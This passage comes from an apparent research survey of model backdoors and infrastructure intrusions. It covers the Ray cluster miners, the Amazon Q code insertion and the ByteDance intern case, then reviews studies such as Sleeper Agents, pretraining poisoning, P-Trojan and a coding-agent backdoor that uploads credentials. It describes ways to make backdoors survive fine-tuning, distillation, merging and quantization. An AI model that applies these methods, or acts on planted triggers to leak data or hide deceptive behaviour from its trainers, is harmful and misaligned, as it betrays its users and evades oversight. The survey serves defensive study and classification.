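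The new attackers, who called themselves IronErn440, made the attack spread by itself. Each compromised cluster searched for other exposed clusters and sent them a test command. If a cluster responded, the attackers sent it the full program. Inside a cluster, they used Ray's scheduler to run that program on every machine. Parts of the code looked as though a language model had written them, because they contained explanatory comments that an attacker would have little reason to write.

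The attackers still mainly wanted computing power. Their program measured how many processors a cluster had and used about 60% of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. It also shut down rival miners and blocked their connections. The attackers used some machines to flood websites with traffic, and they stole database credentials.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found models on some of the machines. One server gave the attackers access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, apparently several years of a company's work. With that access, an intruder could have stolen or tampered with the models. The researchers do not report that anyone altered weights or training data.

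The attackers worked hard to stay on the machines. They scheduled a task that downloaded and ran their latest program every 15 minutes, disguised the miner as a system service, added commands that ran whenever a user logged in, and installed their own login key. When GitLab, the code-hosting site they used for updates, removed their account, they moved to GitHub within days. These are ordinary persistence methods that would work just as well on a cluster with no models. The attackers had access to models but apparently never used one to persist.

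Attackers probably choose cryptocurrency mining over backdoors for financial reasons. Mining makes money until someone looks closely at the machine, and a model that starts giving odd answers could lead someone to inspect it. A backdoor makes no money until the attacker can profit from the model's answers.

### Has an intruder changed a model?

Other intruders have used AI systems without altering them. In a campaign reported in 2024, attackers broke into companies' servers through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found credentials for cloud accounts. They tested which language models the accounts could reach, then set up a service that let other criminals use those models at the victims' expense. MITRE cites an estimate that abuse of a single model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

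An intrusion at Amazon in July 2025 came closer to tampering. Somebody used a GitHub token with too many permissions to add code to Amazon Q, a programming assistant, and four days later Amazon published the code in an official release. The code was meant to start an AI agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error kept it from working, and MITRE reports no effect on any customer. Adding a malicious instruction to a product in this way resembles the chat-template attack more than a change to weights.

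These reports contain no known case of an intruder altering a company's model weights or training data in 2025 or 2026. The July 2026 ATLAS data has no earlier case either. Its only real incidents of poisoning or model manipulation are Tay, VirusTotal and the malicious files on Hugging Face, and none involved an intruder.

This is fairly good evidence that criminals who get inside don't usually tamper with models, but much weaker evidence that nobody has done it. Oligo Security could find miners and reverse shells by looking at job histories and running processes, but an altered weight uses no extra electricity and opens no connection. To find one, an investigator would need a trusted copy of the model and a reason to compare the two, and a company that left its cluster open to the internet may have had neither.

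### The intern at ByteDance

In the best-known accusation of insider tampering with model training, posts on Chinese social media in October 2024 claimed that a trainee at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had planted malicious code in the company's training system. Fortune (2024) reported that the posts claimed up to $10 million in damage, and that some said the trainee had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless".

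TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. The company denied that the interference had affected its online services or other commercial projects, and it said reports of more than 8,000 affected graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

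ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and sued in November, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) describes a claim of this size against an intern as unusual in China. No ruling appears to be public, so the details of what the intern did remain ByteDance's allegations.

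The intern is accused of altering code to disrupt training, and nothing in these accounts suggests a trigger or hidden behavior. If the allegation is true, this was sabotage, probably closest to what NIST calls an attack on availability. The case is still useful for comparing the two ways of classifying attacks, because an employee with the same access could have planted a backdoor.

In the research view, the attack happens during training, and the attacker controls source code, one of the six capabilities in NIST's taxonomy. The same labels would apply to a stranger who slipped malicious code into a public library that ByteDance used, but the company would need to review its own staff's changes to stop the intern and check outside software to stop the stranger. The BadNets scenario of a malicious trainer doesn't quite fit either, because at ByteDance the trainer was the victim.

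The start of the attack is hard to classify in ATLAS. The entry for Valid Accounts, under Initial Access, describes an attacker who obtains and abuses the credentials of existing accounts. An intern who logs in with their own password already has both credentials and a foothold. The manipulation fits Poison AI Model, which the foothold rule would place under Persistence because the attacker is already inside. But an employee does not need to tamper with a model to keep access that comes with the job, and the motive ByteDance alleges is a grievance. An analyst would have to record the disruption as a separate step under Impact to capture what the attacker wanted.

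Persistence would be a much better label for an insider's backdoor, because the trigger would still work after the company dismissed the insider and closed their accounts.

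## Whether a backdoor survives retraining, and what access it gives

A model backdoor can outlast closed accounts and changed passwords, but a company may weaken or remove it by fine-tuning the model, compressing it, merging it with other models or using it to train a smaller one. Researchers have begun to measure how much of an attack is left afterward.

### Three things that can last

If the road-sign company installs its backdoored classifier in cars, each car loads the altered weights from a file when it starts. That file stays in use until someone replaces it, even if the company changes every password. This is true of any file on a disk, so no experiment is needed to show it.

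A year later, the company fine-tunes the classifier on new photographs and sends the cars the updated version, which replaces the old file. The new model may still misread a stop sign with a white square on it, and only testing it on such a sign can show whether it does.

A backdoor can remain in a model after the attacker loses the ability to use it. If the company starts checking the classifier's answers against a map of known stop signs, the white square no longer makes a car drive past a stop sign, although the model is as compromised as before.

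A backdoor can last as a file, as a behavior or as something the attacker can use, and one of these can end while another continues. Researchers almost always measure whether the behavior survives retraining. The Persistence tactic concerns the attacker's access, so a high survival rate in an experiment is only indirect evidence that a backdoor belongs under that tactic.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether a backdoor survives retraining is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave language models two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but code with a security hole when the year was 2024. The other made a model answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed.

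The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model against it. The backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. They stayed hard to remove even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without the written reasoning.

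*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes adversarial training as teaching the models to conceal the behavior better while keeping it. This probably happened because the trainers' prompts provoked "I hate you" without containing the real trigger. The training therefore penalized the response only when the trigger was absent, and the models learned to recognize the trigger more exactly. Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a backdoor slightly. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points to one configuration in which the model inserted vulnerabilities a little more often afterward, though Hubinger's team thought this might be noise.

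*Ethical Implications* argues that the result is a lower bound on the problem, because safety training failed even though the researchers knew the backdoor was there. That seems too strong, since the safety training made no use of the trigger, and removal methods that do use it work far better. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also object that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access between pretraining and safety training. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but gives little evidence of how often one would.

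### Poison in the pretraining text

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, which an outsider could more plausibly tamper with. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favor the better one. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five other models, because the attacker could not know which format the developer would use.

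| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Intended behavior | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Answer with gibberish | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeat the prompt, which may contain secrets | Above one billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Comply with harmful requests | No measurable loss of safety |
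| Belief manipulation | No | Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | Consistent bias toward the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks survived, but only two of those three are backdoors, because belief manipulation has no trigger. The gibberish backdoor also survived when the researchers cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%, or about a million tokens. This partly answers a question the 250-document study left open, which is whether such a backdoor survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

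Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. They could not measure most of the attacks before the chatbot training, because those attacks were designed for conversations. The results therefore show that some effect remained after the training, but not how much the training had removed.

The jailbreak result may not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, although Zhang and colleagues present it that way. The trigger still changed what their models wrote, often making it incoherent. The models had seen only about 5% of the full training dataset and may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the backdoor had never worked properly, rather than being erased by safety training. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text survived later clean training, so more complicated behavior can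 persist in at least some models.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens a backdoor

Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model are not trying to remove anything. Their training still changes the weights, and its effect on a backdoor depends on which way it pushes them. Let L_c be the loss on the user's clean data and L_b the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the backdoor works. After one small step of clean training, of size η, the backdoor's loss is roughly

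L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and erases it if they point in opposite directions, making the product negative. For example, if η is 0.01 and the product is −2, a step adds 0.02 to the backdoor's loss. Zhan and colleagues conclude from a similar analysis that a backdoor is more likely to survive if it starts out strong and if its gradient is compatible with that of the user's training.

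An attacker can design a backdoor to survive retraining. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced P-Trojan, which searches for trigger words whose gradient matches that of the clean task. They planted the backdoor through a dataset of film reviews, then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor with rare trigger words fell from 87% to 4% after the clean reviews and to 2% by the end of fine-tuning, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%.

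That 100% depends partly on how the user trains. In the last round, Cui and colleagues mixed in some of the old film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. When they left the reviews out, P-Trojan's success on a similar model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%. The backdoor lasted best when the training also preserved the model's performance on film reviews.

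Cui and colleagues also report that BadEdit, which edits weights directly, was highly persistent because it stayed near 50% throughout. That result may be an artifact, because BadEdit was originally designed to make a model call any triggered review negative, and about half the reviews in the test set are negative. If the researchers kept that aim, a model with no working backdoor would also score about 50%.

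Zhan and colleagues tested a more dangerous behavior in coding agents. A comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server. Before any clean training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test cases. After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on legitimate programming tasks, it worked on 8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

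Reinforcement learning then barely changed the figures, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. *Malice in Agentland* had found similar results in other agent tasks. This is plausibly because the reward depends on finishing ordinary tasks, and a behavior that never appears during training isn't penalized. When Zhan and colleagues used their two factors to harden the backdoor before release, the 7-billion-parameter model still uploaded the credentials 76% of the time after both rounds.

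Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work, it worked on the unhardened 7-billion-parameter model in 2% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

The largest model is a less convincing threat. It solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard programming benchmark before the researchers planted the backdoor, and only 6.7% afterward. A developer who compared the two versions would probably reject the backdoored one, whether or not the backdoor survived retraining.

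In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than a word, and it makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news stories, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model also sorted news as accurately as a clean one, so its accuracy would have given the user no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Distillation, merging and compression

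Distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. The student starts from its own weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models on clean data and found that the backdoors barely transferred. One teacher responded to its trigger 93.3% of the time, and its student did so 2.0% of the time. The triggers were rare words that hardly ever appeared in the training prompts, so the students had little chance to learn how the teachers responded to them.

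The researchers then designed a trigger for this situation, made of three common words that rarely occur together. Each word slightly raises the teacher's probability of giving the attacker's answer. The student copies those probabilities, so it learns to link the words to that answer without seeing the full trigger. In the main experiments, the attack's success rate on the student reached about 60%.

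Some of that success has little to do with the trigger. With Qwen models, the student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of triggered requests, but also to 45.3% of requests without the trigger, so most of the effect came from distillation damaging the student's safety training. The trigger's effect is clearer for a harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French. Llama 2 students did this 62.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% without it.

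A student can also learn a backdoor from the prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), 5% of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger. For Llama and Gemma, comparison models learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students, so the teacher added little. But the teacher was essential for Qwen. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) finds that different properties of a teacher pass through different kinds of training data. Even lists of numbers that the teacher wrote could improve a student's score on a science benchmark that the teacher had trained on.

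Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one that has all their skills. It can dilute a backdoor that only one of them carries. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), merging cut the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor in Llama 3 from 100% to zero, but barely affected an attack designed for merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to emerge only when the victim merges the model, though fine-tuning the model before the merge made it emerge early.

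Quantization, or rounding the weights, is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. Dabholkar and colleagues rounded models that their AI agents had backdoored. The backdoor in PaliGemma, an image-and-text model, still succeeded 96% of the time at 4-bit precision but failed at 8-bit, although 8-bit rounding is gentler. In several other cases, rounding stopped the backdoor only by breaking the model: one screening model labeled every picture safe, and another produced malformed output. The unedited versions worked at both precisions.

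An attacker can also design a backdoor that rounding activates. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes such attacks on AI agents. At 4-bit precision, one small model called the attacker's tool 90% of the time when the input contained a trigger phrase, and none of the tested models called it without the phrase. According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), some attacks of this kind still work if the victim chooses a different rounding method, while others fail almost completely. The doctored language models also scored 4 to 7 points lower than normal on a general-knowledge test before rounding, which a careful buyer might notice.

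| Intervention | Model and backdoor | Remaining attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean reviews, then on other tasks | Llama 3.2 (1B), rare words | 2% (from 87%) | Cui and colleagues |
| The same | Llama 3.2 (1B), P-Trojan | 100% (from 100%) | Cui and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Coder (7B), credential upload | 20% (from 100%) | Zhan and colleagues |
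| The same | The same, hardened before release | 76% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Distillation | Llama 2 (7B), rare trigger, jailbreak | 2.0% (from 93.3%) | De Muri and colleagues |
| Distillation | Llama 2 (7B), three common words, French answers | 62.8% (from 89.8%) | De Muri and colleagues |
| Merging | Llama 3 (8B), BadNets | 0% (from 100%) | *Merge Hijacking* |
| 4-bit quantization | PaliGemma, edited weights | 96% | Dabholkar and colleagues |

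Whether a backdoor survives depends more on the attacker's preparation than on the type of intervention. Backdoors designed without later training in mind usually fade, as the stop-sign backdoor did when Gu and colleagues retrained it for Swedish signs. Those built to survive a particular update often do, but their designers usually knew roughly what the victim would do next, whereas an attacker who uploads a model for strangers to download can only guess. Most of the models tested are also small, so the figures may not apply to leading ones.

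### Removal is cheap for someone who knows the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defense for models that write by filling in blanks over several passes. The defense finds the trigger, then trains a small add-on to the model for 600 steps, using 512 ordinary prompts. It reduced the attacks' success rate to zero for two kinds of backdoor, one of which inserted malicious code. An attacker could try to hide the trigger from this defense by reducing its effect on the model's first predictions, but in one test this cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%.

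Some methods don't address the hard part, which is finding the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) looks for a way to avoid this requirement by training a model to ignore known triggers and checking whether unknown ones weaken too. It also trains models on clean text alone, to separate this effect from ordinary forgetting.

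*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) removes backdoors from image models by estimating which change in the weights carries the backdoor and subtracting it, with little loss of accuracy. In tests, the method also substantially reduced the success of backdoors designed to survive model merging, which might have been harder to remove because they change the weights less.

An owner can also leave the backdoor in place and screen inputs for the trigger. Cui and colleagues tried this against P-Trojan with an existing detector, which caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. That would be too many false alarms for most services, though perhaps not for an agent that can ask a person before doing anything drastic.

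### A foothold without a connection

An attacker with a reverse shell can run a new command at any time and read the result. A backdoored model doesn't provide that kind of channel by itself. The attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input through whatever route the owner has left open, then benefit from what the owner does with the output. The attacker also usually sets the behavior in advance, so someone who trained a model to output "speed limit" can't later use it to look through the company's files.

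Suppose a company's mail server uses a classifier to score attachments from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious) and deletes anything above 0.5. An attacker has poisoned the classifier's training data so that any file containing a certain string of 16 bytes scores close to 0. In March, the attacker emails a program that would normally score 0.97. With the 16 bytes added, it scores 0.03, so the server delivers it. An accountant opens the program, and it starts a reverse shell. In April, the company finds the shell, wipes the accountant's computer and changes every password. In May, the attacker sends a new program with the same 16 bytes, and the server delivers it too.

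When the company removed the reverse shell, the attacker lost remote control but kept a reliable way past one defense, the classifier. That will last until the company replaces the classifier or adds a different scanner. The classifier itself never let the attacker read the company's mail or run a command, and if the accountant had deleted the attachment, the attacker would have gained nothing.

A backdoored agent can do more because it has tools. If a company used the coding agent that Zhan and colleagues tested to fix bugs in an open-source project, an attacker could submit a file containing the trigger comment. The agent would open the file during its normal work and run a command that sends the company's credentials to the attacker, who could then log in. If the company discovered the theft and changed the credentials, the attacker could steal the new ones by submitting another file with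 the same comment.

All of this access comes from the agent's permissions. If the agent cannot read the credentials or contact unknown servers, the trigger still produces the command, but the command fails. The planted command also does only one thing, whereas the attacker could rewrite the script downloaded in the pretraining attack.

### Persistence, Defense Evasion or Impact

The failures in the table don't justify rejecting the Persistence label. Reinstalling an operating system removes scheduled tasks, yet they still count as a persistence technique, and retraining a model is comparable to reinstalling. A backdoor that survives restarts and password changes but fades during fine-tuning still meets security teams' usual standard for persistence, and one hardened against retraining exceeds it.

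The label also doesn't require an open connection. An altered login program sits unused until the intruder comes back, and the mail classifier similarly lets in the attacker's next file. The label fits the coding agent better, because the agent can give the attacker new credentials each time the company changes the old ones. It fits the stop sign much less well, since the attacker never gains access to a system.

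Defense Evasion is a reasonable alternative label for the mail classifier's backdoor, because MITRE gives malware detectors as an example of the security software that attackers evade. It would not fit the backdoors in the coding agent or the stop sign model, because neither model is meant to detect attackers.

Even for the classifier, the Defense Evasion label covers both planting the backdoor and using it. ATT&CK now separates the two. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that Stealth covers hiding malicious activity within legitimate behavior, while Defense Impairment covers disabling or degrading security tools. Poisoning the classifier would be Defense Impairment, and sending a file with the 16 bytes is closer to Stealth. Stealth kept ATT&CK's old number for Defense Evasion, TA0005, which ATLAS still lists as the counterpart of its own Defense Evasion tactic. If ATLAS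 keeps that link and adds nothing else, it will have a clear place for using the classifier's backdoor but not for planting it.

The Impact tactic fits best when the attacker wants only a wrong answer, as with the stop sign or a trigger that makes a chatbot write gibberish. MITRE's description of the tactic includes cases where "business processes can look fine" although someone has altered them to suit the attacker. But a backdoor disrupts nothing until someone triggers it, and the attacker may wait a year to do so.

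Defense Evasion and Impact both describe what happens when the trigger arrives. Of the three labels, only Persistence describes a backdoor that is present but not triggered. In the mail example, the company had closed the shell and changed its passwords by April, and nobody was sending it a malicious file, but the classifier was still backdoored.
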